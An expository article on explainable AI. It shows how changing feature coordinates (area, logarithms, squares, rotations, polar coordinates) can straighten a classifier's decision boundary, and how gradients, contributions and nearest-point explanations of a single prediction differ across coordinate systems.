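# Explaining a classifier in different features: how a change of coordinates can straighten a decision boundary

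## Decision boundaries, features and what an explanation says

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as a scan to "tumour" or "no tumour", or a loan application to "approve" or "deny". In machine learning, a computer usually fits this function to examples with known classes. The resulting function can be very hard to read, and explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give people a usable explanation of its answers. Most explanations use the same quantities that the classifier takes in, but a rule that is complicated in those quantities can be a short weighted sum in others, just as a circle is easier to describe by distance from its centre than by horizontal and vertical position. Replacing one set of quantities with another is a change of coordinates. The new quantities may merge inputs that used to be distinct, or mean nothing to the person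 reading the explanation.

### A straight boundary

Suppose a courier charges extra for oversize flat parcels, and its classifier takes in two numbers per parcel: length $x_1$ and width $x_2$, in centimetres. These are the features, the quantities that describe an input. Draw length along one axis and width along the other, and every parcel becomes a point in a plane, the feature space. From the two features the classifier computes a single number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. Say the score is

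$$f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$$

and the threshold is 100. A parcel of 50 by 30 scores 110 and counts as oversize. One of 40 by 20 scores 80 and goes at the standard rate.

Any two-class classifier splits its feature space into two regions (Loog, 2017, *Supervised Classification*). The decision boundary is where the regions meet. Here it is the straight line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 100$, which passes through (60, 20) and (40, 30). With three features, a weighted sum equal to a constant gives a plane, and with more it gives a hyperplane. The term "linear boundary" includes lines, planes and hyperplanes.

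A linear boundary allows a very compact explanation, because the two weights and the threshold specify the whole classifier. SLDS LMU's *Marginal Effects*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the standard reading of a linear model, in which changing one feature while holding the others fixed changes the output by the size of the change times that feature's weight. One more centimetre of width adds 2 to the score, whatever the parcel's size. The features' contributions also account for the whole difference between two scores. The first parcel above scores 30 more than the second, with 10 from length and 20 from width.

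The weights still need careful reading because they depend on the units of each feature. If width is measured in millimetres, its weight drops from 2 to 0.2, though no parcel changes class. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, describes a linear model of wages fitted to a 1985 survey. The raw weight on union membership was the largest in size (0.117, against 0.035 for years of experience). Multiplying each weight by the typical spread of its feature moved age, experience and education to the top. This amounts to a change of units, which is a simple change of coordinates, and it changed the ranking of the features.

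A weight also describes the classifier and not the world. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the first feature is a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = d$. Think of a full jam jar and the same jar empty. The best estimate of the signal is $x_1 - x_2$, so the two features get weights of equal size, even though the empty jar carries no information about the jam. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such features suppressor variables, and describe a disease that goes with blood pressure but not with age. Because normal blood pressure shifts with age, a good model may need age just to subtract the shift. (Describe the jam rule by the single new feature $x_1 - x_2$, the weight of the jam, and the puzzle disappears.)

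### A curved boundary, and two ways to straighten it

If the courier uses area instead, the score is $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the threshold is 1,200 square centimetres. The boundary still passes through (60, 20) and (40, 30), but it is now a curve. Width no longer has a fixed weight, because an extra centimetre of width adds 50 to the score of the 50 by 30 parcel and 40 to the score of the 40 by 20 one.

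Dividing the score between the features also gets harder. The larger parcel scores 1,500 and the smaller 800, a difference of 700. If we lengthen the smaller parcel first and then widen it, length accounts for 200 and width for 500. If we widen it first, length accounts for 300 and width for 400. A feature's share in the score of one input is called an attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the task as splitting the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ between the input's score and that of a chosen reference input $x'$, so that the shares add up to the difference. One popular method, the Shapley value, averages over every order in which the features could change, which here gives 250 for length and 450 for width. This is a sensible convention, but it doesn't follow from the classifier itself.

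The shares also depend on the reference. For the same product rule at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey get shares of ½ and ½ when the reference is (0, 0), and 0 and 1 when it is (1, 0). Both answers are valid because they describe different comparisons. Sarpong and Commey also cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With a linear score, the order makes no difference. Each feature's share is its weight times the difference in its value, and a new reference changes the differences but not the weights.

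It would be nice to have that back for the curved rule. A feature map is a function $\varphi$ that turns the original features $x$ into new features $z$. The hope is to find one for which

$$f(x) = g(z), \qquad z = \varphi(x), \qquad g(z) = w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_D z_D + b,$$

so that all the curvature sits in $\varphi$ and what remains is a weighted sum. To linearise a boundary is to choose a feature map under which it becomes linear.

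For the courier, the obvious choice is area, with $z = x_1 x_2$ and $g(z) = z$. This single feature has one weight and accounts for the whole difference of 700. But a 60 by 20 parcel and a 40 by 30 parcel are now the same point, and length and width can't be recovered from area. An explanation in terms of area therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to length.

Another way to straighten the boundary is to take logarithms. With $z_1 = \log x_1$ and $z_2 = \log x_2$, the boundary becomes the straight line $z_1 + z_2 = \log 1200$, about 3.08 in base 10. This map is invertible, meaning that each pair of new features corresponds to exactly one length and width. Both weights are 1, so for every parcel, doubling the length has the same effect on the sum as doubling the width. The reader does have to think in ratios, however. The sum is also the logarithm of the area, so it reproduces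 all of the classifier's decisions but not its scores. That is enough if the explanation is meant to cover only the decisions.

### Training on new features, and re-describing a trained classifier

People use the composition $f(x) = g(z)$ for two quite different jobs, and it's easy to run them together.

The first is building a classifier. Loog describes adding transformed features, such as $x_1^3$, $\sin x_1$ or the product $x_1 x_2$, to the original ones and training a linear classifier on the longer list. The resulting classifier applies the map to a new input and then computes the weighted sum. Its boundary is flat in the new space and typically curved in the old one. Here $f(x) = g(z)$ holds by construction, because the classifier is that composition. Loog stresses that no classifier can recover a measurement that nobody took. For example, if the courier never recorded thickness, no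 function of length and width will produce it.

The second job starts with an existing classifier $f$, which stays fixed. Someone proposes a $\varphi$ and a $g$, and the equation is then a claim that could be false. For example, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) splits a trained image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns the list into class scores. Both parts stay frozen, and the explanation comes from re-expressing the list through a small set of non-negative components. Splitting the classifier doesn't change what it computes, but re-expressing the list might.

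The classifier can be re-described exactly in terms of $\varphi$, as $f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$ for some function $g$, exactly when $\varphi$ never merges two inputs that have different scores. This condition does not guarantee that $g$ is linear. Area satisfies the condition. It merges the 60 by 20 parcel with the 40 by 30 one, but the classifier gives both the same score.

Rounding usually fails, and this has practical consequences. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained the outputs of a fixed income classifier with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Then they changed only the age feature, grouping ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replacing each person's age with the median of the range. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, while the explanation still agreed with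 the predicted class. In some cases age moved by as many as 20 places. Hwang and colleagues note that a lender worried about a discrimination claim could pick the grouping that makes age look harmless.

The two explanations describe different functions unless the classifier already ignored differences of age within each range. The first explains $f(x)$, and the second explains $f(q(x))$, where $q$ is the rounding. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which examines the same kind of set-up, points out that freezing a classifier fixes its parameters but not the input it receives. For KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, the procedure is exactly equivalent to explaining the unchanged classifier for a person with a rounded age, against a background of other people with rounded ages.

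### Trace, approximation, interpretation

In *Towards the Linear Algebra Based Taxonomy of XAI Explanations*, Nõmm (2023) sorts explanations of single predictions into three kinds by the features they use. For numerical data with two classes, he treats an explanation as a set of inequalities that locate an input relative to the decision boundary, each with an optional importance weight. The 50 by 30 parcel under the area rule can illustrate all three kinds.

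A *trace* uses the classifier's own features, with at least one inequality for each. For this parcel, the inequalities are length over 40 and width over 24. Each bound assumes that the other side keeps its actual value, so a 41 by 25 parcel satisfies both inequalities and still goes at the standard rate.

An *approximation* uses only some of those features: length over 40, with no mention of width.

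An *interpretation* uses other features, which a map (Nõmm writes $M_I$) produces from the original ones. The inequalities then locate the mapped input relative to the image of the boundary, which is the set of points the map sends the boundary to. For this parcel, the interpretation is that the area is over 1,200. Nõmm gives two reasons to want an interpretation, which are that the new coordinates can suit human understanding and that they can make the task simpler. As an example of a simpler task, Nõmm gives an ellipse that becomes a flat boundary in squared coordinates.

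He also notes that an approximation is a special case of an interpretation, in which the map just drops some features. This is formally correct, but it puts very different maps under one name. Multiplying length by width maps the curved boundary to the single value 1,200, which separates the classes perfectly. Dropping the width maps the boundary to all positive lengths, which separates nothing. Both maps count as interpretations because the definition doesn't require a map to preserve the decision. Nõmm goes further in his last example, where a classifier trained on three features is explained with three others that merely correlate with them. He grants that one may question how applicable this is, but maintains that the procedure is formally correct.

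He explicitly sets aside human understanding, though he suggests that doctors might follow a classifier of drawing and writing tests more easily if its explanation referred to tremor instead of unfamiliar engineered features. That is plausible, but it's a guess about doctors that we can't check with linear algebra.

### What to ask of a change of features

Any change of features therefore raises three questions: what it simplifies, what it loses, and whether the resulting explanation still describes the classifier. Replacing length and width with area reduces the explanation to a single weight and loses their separate roles, but the explanation still describes the classifier. An explanation that uses rounded age does not describe the classifier.

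The third question concerns faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. If $f(x) = g(z)$ holds for every input, the weighted sum as a whole can't be unfaithful, because it is the same function. Faithfulness has to be measured when the equation holds only roughly, or when the explanation picks out a few features as the ones that mattered, and the measures conflict in these cases. Sufficiency measures whether the score holds up when only the named features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures whether it falls when they are removed. For example, a courier might charge extra if either side of a parcel exceeds 60 centimetres, and explain the charge on a 70 by 70 parcel as "because of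 its length". The parcel would still be oversize if only its width shrank below 60, so the explanation does well on sufficiency, but the same is true if only its length shrank, so the explanation does badly on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues show that each of these two measures, and a third that compares predicted with observed changes in the score, can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They don't pick one as the true measure, because they argue that calling an explanation "accurate" leaves open what it claims, and that this has to be settled by how the explanation is used. Haufe and colleagues add that a good result on such tests is not enough for many purposes, because removing a suppressor variable, such as the empty jam jar, lowers the model's performance, so an explanation that highlights it passes.

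United States law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state its principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure that first merges related features, such as several measures of credit history, into one factor that an applicant can understand, and then divides the score among the merged factors. The applicant would receive reasons in different features from those the classifier used.

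## The ellipse: squaring the coordinates

The boundary of the courier's area rule is an open curve, and logarithms straighten it without giving different parcels the same coordinates. Squaring the features turns an ellipse, which is a closed curve, into a straight line, but it gives some different inputs the same coordinates. Every way of avoiding this has its own drawback.

Suppose a factory drills holes in metal plates, and a classifier accepts or rejects each hole using two features: how far the hole lies to the right of the mark, $x_1$, and how far above it, $x_2$, both in millimetres. Negative values mean left and below. The plates tolerate more error sideways than up and down, so the score is

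$$f(x) = \frac{x_1^2}{9} + \frac{x_2^2}{4}$$

and the classifier accepts a hole if the score is at most 1. The decision boundary is an ellipse around the mark that reaches 3 mm to each side and 2 mm up and down.

### Two squares and a line

Take as new features $z_1 = x_1^2$ and $z_2 = x_2^2$. The boundary becomes

$$\frac{z_1}{9} + \frac{z_2}{4} = 1,$$

a straight line from (9, 0) to (0, 4). Squares are never negative, so every hole lands in the upper right quarter of the new plane, and the accepted holes fill the triangle between the line and the two axes.

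| Hole $(x_1, x_2)$ | Squares $(z_1, z_2)$ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.36 | accept |
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.69 | accept |
| (−2, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.69 | accept |
| (−2, −1) | (4, 1) | 0.69 | accept |
| (3, 0) | (9, 0) | 1.00 | accept (on the boundary) |
| (2.5, 1.5) | (6.25, 2.25) | 1.26 | reject |
| (0, −2.5) | (0, 6.25) | 1.56 | reject |

The hole at (2, 1) is below the boundary in both planes. In the original plane, the ellipse has a height of 1.49 at $x_1 = 2$, and the hole has a height of 1. In the squared plane, the line has a height of 2.22 at $z_1 = 4$, which is 1.49 squared, and the hole's height is still 1. The two descriptions agree for every hole because both use the same arithmetic.

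Three holes in the table map to the same point, (4, 1), and (2, −1) would too. In general, squaring sends the four holes $(\pm x_1, \pm x_2)$ to one point, like folding a sheet of paper along the vertical axis and then the horizontal one, and then stretching it. The classifier already gave those four holes the same score, so the fold doesn't change its decisions, and $f(x) = g(z)$ holds exactly. But an engineer can't tell from $z_1$ and $z_2$ whether the drill drifts to the left.

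Squaring also changes distances. The holes at (2, 0) and (0, 1) are both 1 mm from the edge of the accepted region, but in the squared plane they lie 2.0 and 2.7 units from the line. Someone judging by the squared plane would wrongly think the first hole was closer to rejection in millimetres. The weight on $z_1$ means that each extra unit of $z_1$ adds 1/9 to the score, but the effect of moving a hole 1 mm sideways depends on where it starts. Moving it from 0 to 1 mm adds 1/9, while moving it from 2 to 3 mm adds 5/9.

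### Moving the centre

Now suppose the engineers decide that the best place for the hole is 2 mm to the right of the mark. The boundary moves with it:

$$\frac{(x_1 - 2)^2}{9} + \frac{x_2^2}{4} = 1.$$

The two squares no longer determine whether a hole passes. A hole at (4, 0) scores 4/9 and passes, and a hole at (−4, 0) scores 4 and fails, but both have the squares (16, 0). No rule that uses only $z_1$ and $z_2$, linear or not, can classify both correctly.

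If we multiply out the bracket and collect the constants, we get

$$\tfrac{1}{9}x_1^2 - \tfrac{4}{9}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_2^2 = \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

This is a weighted sum of three features, $x_1^2$, $x_1$ and $x_2^2$, so the boundary is a plane in three dimensions. For the hole at (4, 0) the sum is 16/9 − 16/9 + 0 = 0, which is below 5/9. For the hole at (−4, 0) it is 16/9 + 16/9 + 0 = 32/9, which is well above 5/9. The two holes have the same squared coordinates, so only the $x_1$ feature distinguishes them.

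The other option is to shift first and then square, using $(x_1 - 2)^2$ and $x_2^2$ as the features. These two features are enough to turn the boundary into the same line as for the centred ellipse. The fold now runs along $x_1 = 2$, so it merges (4, 0) with (0, 0). This is harmless because both points have the same score.

These two options are closely related, because the shifted square $(x_1 - 2)^2 = x_1^2 - 4x_1 + 4$ is a weighted sum of $x_1^2$ and $x_1$, plus a constant. Using the shifted square requires knowing the centre in advance. The three separate features work for any centre on the horizontal axis, so they are the natural choice for training a classifier when the boundary is still unknown. The centre can then be calculated from the weights. It is minus the weight on $x_1$ divided by twice the weight on $x_1^2$, here (4/9)/(2/9) = 2. For explaining an existing classifier, shifting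 first seems better to me in every respect but generality, because an engineer can interpret "squared distance from the best position" more easily than a weight of −4/9 on $x_1$.

The example comes from a textbook by Aggarwal (2015), *Data Mining*, and Nõmm borrows it to illustrate an explanation in new features. His version assumes a centre at zero along $x_2$ and lists the new features as $z_1 = x_1^2$, $z_2 = z_2$ and $z_3 = x_2^2$. The middle formula defines nothing and appears to be a misprint for $z_2 = x_1$. The other obvious candidate, $z_2 = x_2$, would suit an ellipse that had moved up or down, which his assumption rules out. Nõmm (2024), in *Data Mining*, a set of lecture slides with the same name as the textbook, prints $z_2 = x_1$ for the ellipse

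$$8(x_1 - 1)^2 + 50(x_2 - 2)^2 = 1.$$

The centre of this ellipse is off both axes, so flattening the boundary takes four features: the two coordinates and their squares. On the boundary, a weighted sum of these features equals −207, with weights of 8 and 50 on the squares of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and −16 and −200 on $x_1$ and $x_2$ themselves.

### Tilting the ellipse

Suppose instead that the centre is back at the mark, but the plates tolerate more error along one diagonal than along the other. Let the boundary be

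$$5x_1^2 - 6x_1x_2 + 5x_2^2 = 8,$$

with the classifier accepting holes for which the left side is at most 8. A hole at (1, 1) gives 4 and passes. A hole at (1, −1) gives 16 and fails. Their squares are identical, and this time adding $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the list doesn't help, because no weighted sum of $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ contains the product $x_1x_2$. The product has to become a feature too. With $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ as the three features, the boundary is a plane with weights 5, −6 and 5.

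Turning the axes by 45 degrees removes the product. Let

$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}},$$

so that $u$ measures the error along the rising diagonal and $v$ the error across it. Then $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = u^2 + v^2$ and $x_1x_2 = (u^2 - v^2)/2$. Substituting these gives $2u^2 + 8v^2 = 8$, or

$$\frac{u^2}{4} + v^2 = 1.$$

This is an upright ellipse again, with half-axes of 2 and 1, and squaring $u$ and $v$ turns it into a line. The rotation is invertible and preserves all distances, so only the squaring merges points.

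The explanation in $u^2$ and $v^2$ has two positive weights, and an engineer can check it by turning the plate. The explanation with the product is harder to read, because the weight of −6 on $x_1x_2$ lowers the weighted sum for errors up and to the right or down and to the left. But it distinguishes more holes. Only the holes at $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(-x_1, -x_2)$ share the same values of $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$, whereas four holes usually share the same $u^2$ and $v^2$.

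### How many terms a quadratic boundary needs

An ellipse that may be shifted and tilted at once needs all five features: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$. The textbook chapter *Learning from Examples* gives the same count, with five dimensions enough for any ellipse and four for a circle anywhere in the plane. (Three will do for the circle, since its equation gives both squares the same weight and $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ can serve as a single feature.)

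With $d$ original features there are $d$ linear terms, $d$ squares and $d(d-1)/2$ products of two different features, so a general quadratic boundary has

$$d + d + \frac{d(d-1)}{2} = \frac{d(d+3)}{2}$$

terms. That is 5 for two features, 65 for ten and 5,150 for a hundred. A short weighted sum was the whole attraction of a linear boundary, and 5,150 weights are not a short sum.

Shifting and rotating the coordinates first shortens it. For an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, the right shift and rotation always leave just $d$ squares, so with a hundred features, 100 terms replace 5,150. But the feature map now contains the information that used to be in the weights. Specifying an ellipsoid takes $d$ coordinates for the centre, $d$ lengths for the half-axes and $d(d-1)/2$ angles for the rotation, which again comes to $d(d+3)/2$ numbers. Each of the hundred squared features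 is also, in general, built from a weighted sum of all hundred original ones, so a reader who can't make sense of those sums gains very little.

Extra terms can also pick up accidental weights in training. Breuel, in *Converting Nonlinear Classification Problems to Linear Ones*, drew 50 random points in a unit square, labelled them by whether they fell inside a circle around (0.5, 0.5), and ran a simple linear learning algorithm on the five features plus a constant. One run ended with weights of about −26.5 and −25.7 on the two squares, 28.3 and 27.4 on the linear terms, and −3.9 on the product. The centre of the learned boundary is (0.498, 0.495), very close to the true centre. The product weight correctly describes the trained classifier, whose boundary is a slightly tilted ellipse, but the true circle has no product term.

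With enough terms, a flat boundary that fits the training data isn't evidence that the features are related to the classes. *Learning from Examples* notes that, special cases aside, $N$ data points are always linearly separable in $N - 1$ dimensions or more. A hundred features and their quadratic terms, 5,150 in all, would typically separate 5,000 points perfectly even if somebody had assigned the classes by tossing a coin.

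According to Nõmm's slides, the only drawback of this approach is having to compute the new features explicitly. Kernel methods let a learning algorithm avoid that work, but a person who wants to read the weights still has just as many features to go through.

### Why no invertible map of the plane can do it

All the two-feature maps so far have the drawback of merging points. No two new features that vary continuously with the old ones can make the ellipse straight without merging points. The proof uses only the fact that a continuous quantity can't change sign without passing through zero.

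Suppose $\varphi$ is a continuous map from the plane into itself that sends different points to different points, and suppose a straight line $L$ separates the images of the accepted holes from the images of the rejected ones. Every point on the ellipse has both accepted and rejected holes arbitrarily close to it. Because $\varphi$ is continuous, the images of these holes also get arbitrarily close to the image of the point, so that image can't lie strictly on either side of $L$ and must lie on $L$ itself. Therefore $\varphi$ sends the whole ellipse into $L$.

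Now walk around the ellipse. Let $h(t)$ be the position along $L$, as if on a ruler, of the image of the point $(3\cos t, 2\sin t)$, and compare each point with the one opposite:

$$\delta(t) = h(t) - h(t + 180^\circ).$$

After half a turn the two points have swapped places, so $\delta(t + 180^\circ) = -\delta(t)$. Since $\delta$ is continuous and takes both some value and its negative, it must be zero at some $t$. There, two opposite points of the ellipse have the same image, which contradicts the assumption that $\varphi$ merges no two points.

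The same argument works for any closed curve that doesn't cross itself. It doesn't apply to the courier's boundary, because that curve isn't closed.

Leaving a gap between the classes doesn't help either. In *Relocation of compact sets in R^n by diffeomorphisms and linear separability*, Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2026) consider two discs of different classes inside a ring of a third class. A smooth invertible map of the plane onto itself preserves enclosure, so the image of the ring still surrounds the images of the discs, and no straight line can separate the ring from the discs.

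A finite sample can hide this problem. In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) studied a kind of network that carries each input along a continuous path to its new position. The paths can't cross, so the network computes an invertible map, and they proved that it cannot separate a disc from a surrounding ring. When they trained it on points sampled from the two regions, it eventually approximated the separation well by squeezing the disc through gaps between the sampled points of the ring. This took much more computation, and the network did badly on new points. Anyone who proposes an invertible change of features as an explanation and checks it only on a data set could be fooled in the same way, because a straight boundary may separate the data in the new features even if the claim about the classifier is false.

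### Fold, cut or add a dimension

The proof assumes that the map is continuous, never sends two points to the same point, and keeps its output in the plane. A map that straightens the ellipse has to violate at least one of these assumptions.

Squaring merges points by folding, and a map that loses information without folding may not work. Ren and Lim (2026) show this in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* with two rings, one for each class, linked like a chain in three-dimensional space. A plane can separate the rings only if their linking number, which counts how often one winds through the other, is zero. Ren and Lim prove that a plain network with three numbers per layer and an activation such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can't get the linking number to zero, however many layers it has. ReLU merges all negative numbers, but it never reverses the order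 of two numbers. The absolute value $|x|$ does, because it folds the number line at zero, and that is enough to unlink the rings. Some networks can build $|x|$ from ReLU by adding a layer's input back to its output, since $|x| = x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

Polar coordinates cut the plane instead. They describe a point by its distance from the centre and its direction. Plain polar coordinates straighten a circle but not this ellipse, whose distance from the centre varies between 2 and 3. Shrinking the horizontal axis by 3 and the vertical one by 2 fixes that. The new features are $\rho$ and $\theta$, with

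$$x_1 = 3\rho\cos\theta, \qquad x_2 = 2\rho\sin\theta, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2}{9} + \frac{x_2^2}{4}},$$

and the boundary is the straight line $\rho = 1$. The angle has no weight in the decision, but it records whether a hole is off to the left or to the right, so the engineer can still detect a drifting drill. Apart from the centre, which has no definite angle, every hole has its own pair of values.

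The drawback is that the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 along the right half of the horizontal axis. A hole at (2, 0.01) has an angle of about 0.4 degrees, and one at (2, −0.01), a fiftieth of a millimetre away, has an angle of about 359.6. An engineer who averaged the two angles would get 180 degrees and conclude that the drill was drifting left, when both holes are off to the right.

Adding a dimension avoids both the fold and the cut. If we keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ and add the score $s = x_1^2/9 + x_2^2/4$ as a height, the flat plane becomes a bowl, and the horizontal plane $s = 1$ meets the bowl directly above the ellipse. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the straight boundary is now a plane, which can contain a closed curve, rather than a line.

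Yang and colleagues prove that one extra dimension is enough to make any finite number of closed, bounded sets linearly separable, as long as the sets have no points in common. Dupont and colleagues found that adding dimensions raised their networks' test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 53.7% to 60.6% with the same number of parameters.

The general result, though, explains almost nothing about a classifier. For two linked rings, Yang and colleagues set the extra coordinate to zero on one ring and a large constant on the other, so it simply encodes the class label. The height of the bowl has the same problem because it is the score that needed explaining. A list such as $x_1^2$, $x_1$, $x_2^2$ and $x_2$ is more useful because anyone can compute it without the classifier. It also keeps different points distinct, since it includes $x_1$ and $x_2$ themselves.

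### Weights that describe no possible change

The drawback of the longer list is easiest to see in one dimension. Breuel separates the numbers between 0 and 1 from all others by sending each number $x$ to the point $(x, x^2)$. This turns the number line into a parabola, and the straight line through (0, 0) and (1, 1) separates the part between those two points from the rest. But the data lie only on the parabola, while points off it also fall on one side of the line or the other. One such point is (0.5, 0.1), which doesn't correspond to any number because the square of 0.5 is 0.25.

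The shifted ellipse has the same problem, which undermines the usual reading of the weights. The weight on $x_1$ is −4/9, which would normally mean that moving a hole 1 mm to the right, with the other features fixed, lowers the score by 4/9. A hole can't move from $x_1 = 4$ to $x_1 = 5$ while $x_1^2$ stays at 16. The move also raises $x_1^2$ to 25, which adds 1 to the score, so the score rises by 5/9 instead of falling.

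Raising $x_1^2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed is just as impossible, so the two weights have a practical meaning only together. They form the curve $\tfrac{1}{9}x_1^2 - \tfrac{4}{9}x_1$, which falls until $x_1 = 2$ and rises afterwards. Either of the folded features, $(x_1 - 2)^2$ and $x_2^2$, can change while the other stays fixed, because any pair of non-negative values belongs to some real hole.

The difficulty grows with the number of features. With ten original features, the data lie on a ten-dimensional surface in a 65-dimensional space. Each original feature appears in 11 of the 65 terms (once alone, once squared and nine times in a product), so changing it generally changes all 11.

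## One prediction explained in both sets of coordinates

In the centred ellipse example, the two squares can change independently, so their weights describe changes that can happen. This allows a fair comparison between explanations of a single prediction in the original features and in the squares. Both sets of features describe the classifier exactly, but the explanations can differ on which error mattered more and what would have changed the decision.

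Take the hole at (2, 1), which is 2 mm to the right of the mark and 1 mm above it. Subtracting the earlier score from 1 gives a score that is higher for better holes:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{x_1^2}{9} - \frac{x_2^2}{4} = 1 - \frac{z_1}{9} - \frac{z_2}{4}.$$

The classifier accepts a hole if this score is at least 0. A hole exactly on the mark scores 1, and the hole at (2, 1) scores 0.306.

### Gradients and contributions

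The gradient of a score lists, for each feature, how fast the score changes when that feature alone increases slightly. Here it is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{2x_1}{9} = -0.444, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{x_2}{2} = -0.5.$$

Moving the hole slightly further up lowers the score more than moving it the same distance to the right, so the vertical error ranks first.

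In the squares the score is a weighted sum, and each feature contributes its weight times its value. That is −4/9 = −0.444 for the horizontal error and −1/4 = −0.25 for the vertical one, so the horizontal error ranks first. The contributions add up to −0.694, exactly the gap between this hole and a perfect one. (The two values of −0.444 are a coincidence. One is a rate per millimetre and the other is an amount of score.)

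The reversal comes from the difference between what the gradient and the contributions measure, not from the change of coordinates. The gradient describes what a small further movement would do, while the contributions divide up the loss so far. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls methods of these two types local and global, and illustrates them with a linear model of the capital that two investments produce in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra dollar produces far more in the second investment. But if someone put 50,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 52,500 dollars and the second 10,000. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) expresses the same distinction as two symmetry conditions. For the score $x + y$, weak symmetry requires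 equal attributions only when $x$ and $y$ are equal, and strong symmetry always requires them. The gradient satisfies both conditions, but the contributions satisfy only weak symmetry.

To isolate the effect of the coordinates, we have to compare one gradient with another. In the squares, the gradient is (−0.111, −0.25) for every hole. At (2, 1) this also ranks the vertical error first, so the coordinates make no difference to the ranking there. At (2.5, 1), which the classifier still accepts, they do. The gradient in millimetres is (−0.556, −0.5), which ranks the horizontal error first, while the gradient in the squares still ranks the vertical one first. The chain rule gives the exact relation:

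$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 2x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}.$$

The factor $2x_i$ is the rate at which $x_i^2$ changes with $x_i$. It is zero at the mark, so neither error has any importance there when measured by the gradient in millimetres, though both do when measured by the gradient in the squares.

A change of units can also reorder the entries of a gradient, as it reordered the weights of the wage model. With the horizontal error in centimetres, the gradient at (2, 1) becomes (−4.44, −0.5). *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves a related result about a network's weights instead of its inputs. When components are products of two factors, scaling one factor up and the other down leaves the function unchanged, but suitable scales can put any chosen set of components at the top of a ranking by gradient size.

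### Gradient times input

A popular attempt to turn a gradient into contributions is to multiply each rate by the value of its feature. For the hole at (2, 1), this gives −0.889 and −0.5, exactly twice the contributions in the squares. The chain rule explains why:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_i \cdot 2x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = 2\,z_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}.$$

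The score falls slowly near the mark and faster further out. Gradient times input applies the final, steepest rate to the whole distance, and for a square the final rate is twice the average. Its attributions therefore add up to −1.389, although the score fell by only 0.694. Sarpong and Commey note that gradient times input accounts for the exact difference only when the score is linear.

Doubling both numbers doesn't change their order, but only because both features are raised to the same power. Suppose the vertical term were $x_2^4/16$, which still allows 2 mm up and down. A hole at (2, 1.6) would then lose 0.444 for its horizontal error and 0.410 for its vertical error. Gradient times input would double the horizontal loss to 0.889 but quadruple the vertical loss to 1.638, so it would rank the vertical error first.

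Gradient times input also depends on where the measurements start. Suppose the engineer measures from the corner of the plate and the mark is at (10, 10). The hole is now at (12, 11), and the classifier, rewritten to match, gives the same score and the same gradient. But the values of gradient times input are now −5.33 and −5.5, which mostly reflect the distance to the corner and rank the vertical error first.

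### The smallest change that would bring the hole to the limit

A nearest-point explanation gives the point on the decision boundary that is closest to the input. It shows the engineer the smallest change to the input that would have put the decision in doubt. Both the point and the size of the change depend on how we measure distance.

| Measure of distance | Nearest boundary point | Move right (mm) | Move up (mm) |
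|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in millimetres | (2.25, 1.33) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Straight line in the squares | (2.11, 1.42) | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Straight line, each error as a fraction of its limit | (2.40, 1.20) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Millimetres right plus millimetres up | (2.00, 1.49) | 0 | 0.49 |

In the squares, the boundary is a line, so the shortest path to it is perpendicular. This path leads from (4, 1) to about (4.45, 2.02), and taking square roots converts that point back to millimetres. It is 0.44 mm from the hole, while the nearest point in millimetres is 0.41 mm away. Measured in the squares, the first point is 1.12 from the hole and the second is 1.29, so which point is nearest depends on the coordinates. The shortest path in the squares goes more steeply upward because, near this hole, moving 1 mm to the right covers about 4 units in the squares and moving 1 mm up covers only about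 2.

The third row divides the horizontal error by 3 and the vertical error by 2. This turns the ellipse into a circle, so the shortest path to it runs straight out from the centre. The change of units alone makes the horizontal movement larger than the vertical one.

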